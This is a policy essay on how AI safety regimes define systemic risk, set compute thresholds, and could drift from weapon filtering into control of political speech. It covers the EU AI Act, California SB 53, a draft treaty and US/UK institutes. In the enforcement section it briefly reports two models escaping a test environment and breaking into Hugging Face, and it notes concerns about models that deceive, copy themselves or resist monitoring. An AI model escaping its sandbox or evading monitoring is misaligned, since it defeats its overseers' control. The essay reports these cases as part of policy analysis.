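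The Commission soon applied this law to elections. In December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, the Commission opened a case on whether TikTok had properly managed the risks to that election. Investigators can examine how TikTok recommends videos and handles political advertising, but they have no agreed figure for how much harm to civic discourse is too much, whereas both sides in the MetLife case could argue about dollar amounts.

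### The AI Act's definition, phrase by phrase

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk, and the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the definition alongside *Article 51*. The table breaks the definition into its parts.

| Phrase | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" | The risk comes from what the most advanced models can do | Which models those are changes every few months |
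| "having a significant impact on the Union market due to their reach" | The models affect the EU market, for example because many companies use them | How large an impact is "significant" |
| "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | The harm has happened, or someone could reasonably expect it | How likely the harm has to be |
| "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole" | The harm affects at least one of these | What harm to society as a whole includes |
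| "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain" | The harm can spread through products built on the model | Very little, because most flaws in a popular model can spread this way |

The word "specific" limits the definition most. *Recital 111* of the Act describes high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Even a large volume of spam is probably not a systemic risk if a five-year-old model writes spam as well as the newest one does.

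The definition's reference to the market could be another limit, but developers do not seem to read it that way. Read literally, the definition covers harmful effects only if they cause a significant impact on the EU market, which would fit a law based mainly on the Union's power to regulate its market. Damage to democracy that did not affect trade would then fall outside the definition. Yet one company's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) describes systemic risks as those that could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or "society at large", without mentioning the market.

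### How a model is classified

A model falls under the systemic-risk rules if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10^25 calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP), a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The developer must notify the Commission but can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk (EY, 2025). The Commission then decides whether to accept the argument.

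The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its performance on tests and its number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The model behind a popular accounting assistant could easily meet that criterion. The Commission would still have to find that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

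The Commission can change the thresholds and the annex through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers granted by legislators. It could raise the compute threshold to exempt older models, or keep it the same as cheaper computing brings more models under the rules. The European Parliament or the Council, where member governments vote, can block a delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. A single government cannot block an act alone, whereas a single WHO member can opt out of an amendment to the health regulations.

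The Commission cannot use a delegated act to rewrite the definition of systemic risk, because the EU treaties limit such acts to the non-essential parts of a law. The Commission has much more influence over which risks developers look for.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, describes how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet their duties under the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

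According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code describes harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalized targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The other three risks fit easily within most definitions of catastrophic risk, but manipulation can cause serious political harm without killing anyone.

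Developers must also look for other systemic risks. They start with the five kinds of harm in the Act's definition and list what their model might cause, considering past incidents and information from the Commission's AI Office. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples that range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. Developers then decide which of the listed risks are systemic, write scenarios of how each could happen, and test the model. In the Code's first commitment, signatories promise to keep systemic risks "acceptable", and each company proposes its own criteria for what that means.

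The drafters narrowed the list of compulsory risks over successive drafts. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. By March 2025 the drafters had moved discrimination to a list of further risks that companies might consider, and treated automated research as a possible source of other risks. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also dropped the numerical performance indicators from earlier drafts. It had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final Code has ten. Manipulation remained on the compulsory list throughout.

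### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

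In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk.

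By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter from campaigners and researchers who want the Commission to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines. The known questions are about hacking and loss of control, the subjects closest to catastrophic risk. Nobody has yet shown that the Commission is using the model rules to police political speech, and safety-focused critics think it is doing too little.

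The July amendment to the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), connected the model rules more closely with the Digital Services Act, the law on platforms. It did not delay the model rules or their enforcement, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* points out. Under the amendment, the yearly risk assessment required by the Digital Services Act, which includes elections, is the "first point of entry" for assessing the platform systems that the AI Office now supervises. Officials who enforce the platform law may ask the AI Office for its opinion. They can use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

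### The case for and against an open term

Critics of open terms can object that systemic risk has no agreed measure. MetLife could show that the council had ignored $48.7 billion of collateral, but a developer has no comparable figure to show that its chatbot does not harm civic discourse. The phrase "the society as a whole" makes disproving harm even harder, because it could include loneliness, cheating at school or the loss of office jobs. The AI Office can also encourage revisions of the Code, and no parliament has to vote on them. An official who wanted the Office to study loneliness could therefore start by suggesting that developers consider it as a further risk.

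The strongest argument against a closed list is that it misses new dangers, as the AI Act's list did. In 2024, legislators banned eight AI practices, such as social scoring, but not apps that make nude images of people without their consent. These apps spread widely, and the July 2026 amendment added a ban on them, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists as the ninth. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force. A general duty to prevent serious harm to fundamental rights might have let officials act sooner.

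The delay did make the ban more precise. Legislators limited it to realistic depictions of identifiable people, left out cartoons and consensual images, and specified what safeguards a company could adopt. Stretching a general phrase to cover the apps would probably have been faster but left companies less certain about what was legal. An open-ended term seems easier to justify for deciding what to investigate than what to ban. The Code uses such a term for more than investigation, because a developer that finds an unacceptable risk must also reduce it.

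### Counting deaths and damage

California's Senate Bill 53 instead sets a numerical threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this focus on catastrophic harm with concerns such as misinformation and privacy. Lawmakers can change a number too, but anyone who compares versions of the bill can see the change. An earlier version required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California Assembly analysis, and lawmakers halved that figure before passing the bill.

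The yearly review of definitions in California's SB 53 does not cover "catastrophic risk" (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). State officials can therefore use the review to propose that the law cover more companies, but not more kinds of harm.

Numbers do not remove the need for judgement, because the law covers a "foreseeable and material risk" without stating how likely the harm must be. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone to kill a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths a year, but lawyers could dispute whether such a small chance is "material". A version of New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That wording would probably exclude this risk.

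A per-incident threshold also misses harm that builds up slowly. If a chatbot gave bad medical advice that killed 500 people one at a time, the total would be almost ten times California's threshold, but no single incident would reach it.

### One chatbot under each definition

Suppose a company trains a chatbot with 3 × 10^26 operations, and 60 million people in the EU use it every month. Before a national election, researchers find that talking to it about politics for ten minutes moves undecided voters four percentage points towards one party. The company did not intend this, and most of what the chatbot tells voters is accurate.

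| Definition | Does it cover the effect on voters? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act | No | The company's business is not mainly financial |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, if the chatbot is part of a very large platform or search engine | Elections are on the list of risks |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Probably | The effect on society is foreseeable, though the company could argue that older models persuade just as well |
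| Code of Practice | The company must assess it | Manipulation is a compulsory subject, but accurate arguments may not count as manipulation |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Probably not | The ban requires manipulative or deceptive techniques and significant harm |
| California's SB 53 | No | The effect involves no deaths, no property damage and none of the three listed kinds of conduct |

If the chatbot invented scandals about one candidate, the AI Act's ban might apply, and the effect would clearly count as manipulation under the Code. The result in California would not change, even if the false stories decided a national election.

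Most drafters of a charter for an international AI agency would want the agency to investigate a model that can manipulate the people who control dangerous systems. If they copied the EU's definition, the agency would probably have to study the voters as well. If they copied California's, election authorities would have to deal with the chatbot. The agency might also have no authority over a manipulative model until someone could link it to a large number of deaths.

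## How cheaper computing brings ordinary software under the rules

An agency can end up regulating ordinary software even without an ambitious official, vague wording or a crisis. Developers need less computing each year to build a model with a given ability. An agency that has to keep a dangerous ability out of general reach must therefore keep lowering its compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which its rules apply. Each reduction brings more companies and people under the rules. Members could vote for every reduction, so the agency's reach could grow without agency slack, which is when an agency acts against its members' wishes.

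### A falling threshold in numbers

Suppose that training a model able to guide someone through making a pandemic virus takes 10^25 FLOP, and that this requirement falls threefold each year. After five years, the training would take 10^25 ÷ 3^5, or about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, each chip performs about 10^21 operations in 30 days. A 30-day training run would then need about 9,600 chips at the start and about 40 five years later.

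Forty chips are much easier to buy and to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 40 would cost about $1.25 million. It says intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but finding one with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

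If the agency leaves its threshold at 10^25, anyone with 40 chips can eventually build the virus model without telling the agency. If it lowers the threshold to 4 × 10^22, a company that spends a month training its own accounting assistant on 40 chips has to ask for approval. This applies even if the assistant has learned nothing about viruses, because a compute threshold measures only how much calculation went into a model.

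### How fast the requirement falls

The threefold rate is close to a 2024 estimate of 2.83 times a year, reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, so the example uses the slow end of the current range. The table shows how much the rate matters and includes a slower one for comparison.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | FLOP needed after five years | Hardware needed after five years | Time until 16 chips are enough for a 30-day run |
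|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 × 10^23 | About 300 chips for 30 days | 9.2 years |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^22 | About 40 chips for 30 days | 5.8 years |
| 10 times | 10^20 | One chip for about 3 days | 2.8 years |
| 60 times | 1.3 × 10^16 | One chip for about half a minute | 1.6 years |

The last row is hard to believe, and the fastest rates probably cannot last for five years. But a rate of 60 would need to last only about 19 months for 16 chips to be enough for the run.

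Researchers disagree so widely in part because they have few good comparisons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar amounts of computation and finds yearly gains between 0.1 and 1.6 units on its capability scale. It also warns that a careless calculation could show a yearly improvement of 5^12 times, or about 244 million.

The computing needed to reach a given capability may also fall more slowly for small developers. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the switch to a network design called the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data may account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. Both changes helped large training runs more than small ones. If that pattern continues, someone with 40 chips will benefit less than the table suggests, and a cap on large runs might slow measured progress.

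*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, that would cut the price of the chips for the virus model from about $300 million to about $330,000 in five years.

### A threshold that never moves

Even if legislators instead set a fixed threshold, more models would cross it because developers keep spending more on training. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many would do so. They projected that the computing power used for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, assigned 30 to 40 per cent of it to training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

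| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

These are median forecasts. For 2028, the 90 per cent range is 103 to 306 models above 10^25, the EU's threshold, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, California's. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. But they had fitted the method to data from those same years, which weakens the check. Their medians may also be too low, since their database includes only notable models. On the other hand, a law could cover fewer models than forecast, because some developers will never offer their models where it applies.

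Even 306 models is a small number compared with all the software in the world. Until at least 2028, a fixed threshold at this level would mostly burden AI developers and the officials who supervise them. It would affect the accounting assistant mainly through the large model its maker built it on.

A fixed threshold also gets worse at identifying dangerous models over time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, GPT-4 scores 126 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore covers GPT-4 but not the more capable Kimi K2.5. Officials could still cover Kimi K2.5 if they had the power to designate models individually, as they do in the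 EU.

### One narrow aim in a draft treaty

The draft agreement on superintelligence has a single aim, which is to stop anyone from building AI capable of destroying humanity before it is safe to do so. To achieve it, the drafters set three levels of control over training:

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance by American and Chinese inspectors, using only techniques on an approved list |
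| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

A separate rule bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that existed before the agreement. The drafters set the main limit below the frontier to allow for better algorithms. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP.

Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A company that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train an accounting assistant would be in the same legal position as a secret superintelligence project.

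The rules on hardware reach further and would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility, though they could still use it remotely. The drafters chose 16 partly because that many chips need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Selling non-AI chips to a country outside the agreement would also require authorization if the chips were made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, as smartphone chips are.

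The draft would also restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, let developers spread training across many small sites, or improve AI chips. For the most sensitive topics, governments would have to prevent teaching and publishing as well as research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, including some in neighbouring fields, and monitor their workplaces.

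The drafters want to restrict research because the computing needed to reach a given AI ability keeps falling. If it falls threefold each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to shrink to one chip in about two and a half years, and eventually home computers would become dangerous. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would rather restrict researchers, of whom they count about 5,000 at the leading AI companies, than watch millions of computer owners. Barnett, one of the draft's four authors, also concludes that holding back AI for more than a few months would require some limits on research. This is not independent support, but the arithmetic is the same whoever does it. Keeping a given ability out of reach for decades requires either slowing the research or monitoring ever smaller computers.

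The head of the agency's technical body could immediately change the training limits, the cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting posed a security risk. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. The council could also amend the agreement without a vote by the other parties.

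A lower threshold would therefore be an adaptation that Washington and Beijing had chosen. Brazil could recommend changes but could refuse one only by leaving, which would require giving 12 months' notice and giving up or disabling its large chip clusters.

The draft would change little for most people at first, because they could still use existing models. It defines AI very broadly, though the drafters admit that the definition should not cover obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers. In practice, the 10^22 limit would protect a spellcheck developer much better than the definition, as long as nobody lowered it.

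### How long control over the largest developers would work

An agency could avoid most of this by regulating only the few companies with the most capable models. That would keep a dangerous ability out of general reach only until someone released an open-weight model with the same ability. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

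The best open-weight models are less than a year behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. In autumn 2026 it found lags of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests seem more reliable because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen.

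Suppose a leading company's model gains the ability to design a dangerous virus in January 2027. On these estimates, an open-weight model could do the same between May and November. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched frontier models within a year, so the ability might reach home computers by January 2028. An agency that needed six months to agree on a rule could finish after the open-weight model was public.

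These lags measure general performance. A particular dangerous ability could spread more slowly, especially if developers removed the relevant material from their training data. But some harmful abilities have already spread. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

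Nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which discourages casual misuse, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the sharing of weights as irreversible. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. If the agency still wanted to prevent the harm, it would have to monitor the people who run models, including many who have never trained one.

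### Ways to keep the rules narrow

Governments could write rules that bind only developers, so that an accountant who asks a chatbot about tax would have no duties, however low the threshold fell. Such rules could still cover the many software companies that adapt models others have trained. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU's duties could extend to companies that modify a model, and the draft treaty's limit on further training would also apply to them. As training becomes cheaper, more users will also be developers.

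Exemptions for particular uses could help those companies. The draft agreement lets the agency exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and it leaves research on specific applications unrestricted if it does not advance general abilities. The agency could exempt accounting too. But the head of the agency would decide, subject to an American or Chinese veto, so an industry without an exemption would have to ask for one. An exemption for accounting would also be hard to apply to an assistant built on a general-purpose model, because it could also discuss biology.

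A threshold that rises by default would keep the number of regulated models steady. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, only 14 to 16 new models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest. However, a rising threshold would miss dangerous models as the computing they need falls. If the threshold starts at 10^25 and rises fourfold each year, it reaches about 10^28 after five years, roughly 250,000 times the 4 × 10^22 that the virus model needs by then. The example charter supports both raising and lowering the threshold, since "frontier AI" suggests raising it as the largest models grow and "prevent catastrophic harm" suggests lowering it as dangerous models need less computing.

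Finke proposes step-by-step increases in a cap on training computation, once agreed conditions show that the risk has fallen. This would tie the cap to safety instead of spending. Finke warns that companies would work to satisfy the conditions whatever their purpose, and that others might try to keep the cap even after AI had become safe. Models allowed under the cap would also keep improving, because a limit on computation does not stop progress in data and algorithms.

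Governments could also accept that controlling the leading developers delays the spread of a dangerous ability by only some months, and use that time to prepare. This seems most promising for cyberattacks, because companies can repair software quickly once they know about a flaw. It is less promising for engineered viruses, and the superintelligence agreement argues that some technologies will favour attackers whatever defenders do. An agency whose task was to delay the spread of a dangerous ability could stop regulating that ability once it was widely available. The example charter instead requires the agency to "prevent" the harm, so the agency's lawyers could argue that its task continues even when every home computer can run the model.

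## From preventing catastrophic misuse to controlling content and speech

An agency that cannot prevent people from getting access to a dangerous model may still try to control its output. Leading developers already train their models to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, and few people object. Critics worry that once officials have a working system for deciding which answers nobody may receive, they could order developers to use it on political arguments, false claims or extremist writing.

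### The steps from weapon instructions to political speech

Under the example charter, this change could happen in five steps, and each one needs something different to be true.

| Step | What would have to be true | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers withhold instructions for a mass-casualty weapon | The instructions help people do something they could not easily do otherwise | Very little, since leading developers already do this |
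| The agency requires developers to filter outputs | Voluntary refusals are not enough, and filters add something to other controls | Members could rely on other controls, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA |
| Developers build the filters and hire reviewers | People use the models on the developers' own servers | Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove the filter |
| Officials call persuasion, falsehood or extremism a safety risk | The charter's words allow it, or members accept it | A narrow definition, a court or objecting members |
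| The agency orders developers to filter that material too | The agency can give such orders, and filters can recognize the material | Free-expression law, or developers and governments that refuse |

Having a filter probably matters less than critics think, because large AI companies already filter sexual content and praise for terrorism, partly to protect their reputations. A government that wanted to control political answers could use those filters without a safety agency. The agency would add the authority to give every large developer the same order and the staff to check that they obeyed. But its reviewers would be harder to reuse, since a virologist who can spot a dangerous laboratory protocol has no special ability to judge a claim about voting machines.

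Officials may need only a new definition to call something a safety risk. The EU's Code of Practice already lists harmful manipulation alongside biological weapons. Making developers block particular political answers would take much more effort, because officials would still need the power to order it.

### How the database of terrorist content widened

Internet companies have already extended a technique for filtering child sexual abuse images to terrorist content. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns each image into a hash, a string of numbers that works like a fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of child sexual abuse images that investigators have already identified. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced that they would share hashes of terrorist images and videos.

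The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which those companies founded, now runs the shared database. GIFCT began with images and videos from groups and people on the UN Security Council's sanctions list. In 2019, the year a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, it added attackers' footage of their own violence. After a review in 2021, it added attackers' manifestos and links to pages that host terrorist material. GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) also lists publications that carry a terrorist group's branding.

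GIFCT had deliberately kept the database narrow. When it asked for proposals on widening the database in 2021, it explained in *Briefing Papers on the Feasibility of Broadening our Hash-Sharing Database’s Taxonomy Framework* that sharing hashes was sensitive and that members needed categories they could all accept. The UN list provided these, but the terrorist groups on it are mostly linked to al-Qaeda, Islamic State or the Taliban. ASIS International's *Tech Counterterrorism Organization Expands Focus to Include Ethnonationalists, Domestic Extremists* points out that the old rules left out the manifestos of far-right killers such as Anders Breivik in Norway. GIFCT widened the database partly to correct this bias.

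Treating attackers alike whatever their ideology is hard to object to, but it requires someone to judge whether a document meets GIFCT's criteria for extremist behaviour, whereas anyone can look up whether a group is on a UN list. The database also moved from pictures of violence towards written arguments. By March 2023 it included hashes of manifestos in PDF form, according to GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023).

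The database has still not become a general tool against political speech. All the added material is connected to terrorism or violent extremism, and each member company decides for itself what to do when it finds a match. GIFCT also planned changes during 2025 to make the database more accurate and transparent, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

An AI filter could catch more than hash matching does with the same categories. A hash finds exact or slightly altered copies of a manifesto, but it will not match a newspaper column that makes a similar argument about immigration. A filter that learns from examples might well flag the column, because it looks for similar meaning. Developers who filtered "terrorist manifestos" could therefore suppress lawful opinions even if nobody widened the category again.

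### Political content and technical safety in China's rules

China's rules on generative AI have restricted political content from the start, so they are not an example of a safety mandate that gradually expanded. But they show how one set of procedures can cover both safety and political content. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the country's image. The same article bans content that promotes terrorism and requires measures against discrimination.

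A technical document from February 2024 turned these duties into tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups, from violations of socialist values to inaccurate answers in specialized services such as medicine. A provider needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95 per cent of sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of sampled questions that it should answer. The same document tells developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological and chemical weapons. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, covers all of this.

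The effects extend beyond questions about China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes an experiment that asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition groups and ethnic minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to official Chinese messages in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Sometimes the models stopped mentioning the country in the question. A filter or training method that responds to a topic can thus affect answers that its designers had no reason to control.

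Control is weaker when others can build on a model. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model whose output denied that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China. The output of a second model, derived from the first, said there was such evidence.

### Britain and the United States rename their institutes

Governments have also removed speech from a safety body's work. When Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, he wanted it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to *The Independent*. On February 14, 2025, a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government promised that the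 institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Ten days later, the technology secretary told Parliament in a statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name better described what the staff had always done. He added that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. His account is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, although the institute's staff may have spent little time on speech in practice. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

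The British institute became narrower in some respects, but it also gained a criminal misuse team to study crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. These crimes are serious but are not catastrophic risks, and the images are a kind of content.

On June 3, 2025, the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" but gave no example. CAISI's new tasks included voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but also assessments of "malign foreign influence" from U.S. adversaries' AI systems.

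Less than four months later, CAISI was scoring AI models on their political answers. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. In December 2025 CAISI published a "CCP alignment score", the average share of the party's talking points that a model agrees with. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English.

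CAISI was measuring another government's censorship and did not order anyone to change an answer. But to calculate such a score, officials have to decide which political claims are misleading. The phrase "malign foreign influence" gave them a reason to do so, even though the agency's founders had just condemned censorship.

CAISI's later evaluations have been narrower. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and published no political score. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested another Chinese model only for its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

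### The American order against "woke" AI

President Trump, from the opposite political side, also set conditions on content. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), his executive order of July 23, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when people ask for facts and that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The order counts including concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of that ideology.

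The order applies to government purchases, and Trump wrote in it that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. It also lets vendors meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing the instructions and tests behind a model's political judgements. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, still expects the order to promote censorship. A developer might find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government.

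In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House budget director told agencies how to apply the order (Vought, 2025). They must demand a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies that want more information may also ask which outputs a developer restricts through "content moderation and safety filters". A filter against weapon instructions could thus come up in a review of political neutrality. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

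The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, then drafted a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause required neutrality and barred models from refusing government requests because of a vendor's own policies, which are the source of many safety refusals. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir had major objections to a revised draft, including its "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

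The GSA dropped most of the neutrality wording from the version it issued in autumn 2026. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government kept the right to test models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. It can also suspend a model at any time. Officials may therefore apply the same tests and penalty to a dangerous answer and an ideological one. This closely resembles the last step from controlling weapon instructions to controlling speech, although it applies only to models the government buys.

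Pressure from companies softened the GSA's clause but did not end the policy. In October 2026, the Pentagon gave its buyers template language for enforcing both principles and told them compliance was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

Courts can also limit what officials do to a developer. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the administration's attempts to punish and ban the AI company Anthropic were unlawful (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). The Pentagon's actions had included designating the company a supply chain risk.

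### The free-expression test in Article 19

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 parties, contains the main international test for limits on speech. Article 19 protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds", so a person who asks a chatbot a question has rights under the treaty, whether or not the chatbot has any.

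A government may restrict this freedom only if the restriction passes three tests:

- **Legality:** a law provides for the restriction. The UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the treaty, explained in 2011 that the law must be precise enough for people to follow and must not give officials unlimited discretion.
- **Legitimate aim:** the restriction protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
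- **Necessity:** the government can show a direct and immediate connection between the speech and the threat, and no milder measure would work.

The results for three invented cases would probably be as follows.

| Output | Legality | Legitimate aim | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete protocol for making a pandemic virus | Met if the law specifies the agents and kinds of help it covers | Public health and national security | Probably met, because nobody could reverse an outbreak |
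| A deepfake, or realistic AI-made video, of a candidate taking a bribe | Met if the law covers only realistic fakes that could deceive voters | The candidate's reputation and citizens' right to vote | A label may be enough, though removal is easier to justify the day before a vote |
| An accurate and persuasive essay urging voters to leave the AI agency | Not met by a ban on "harmful persuasion", which is too vague | Hard to find one, since political speech exists to change votes | Not met |

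The result for the virus protocol would be less certain if every step were in standard textbooks, because withholding it might then protect nobody. The deepfake case depends on deception about a real person. A false opinion is not enough to justify a ban, because the Human Rights Committee says the Covenant does not permit general bans on expressing mistaken opinions. An obvious parody of the candidate would also be hard to ban.

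The essay might look more dangerous if a campaign used a chatbot to send each of ten million voters a personalized version. Even then, a government could act against fake accounts or require the campaign to disclose who paid. Neither measure requires an official to decide whether the argument is harmful.

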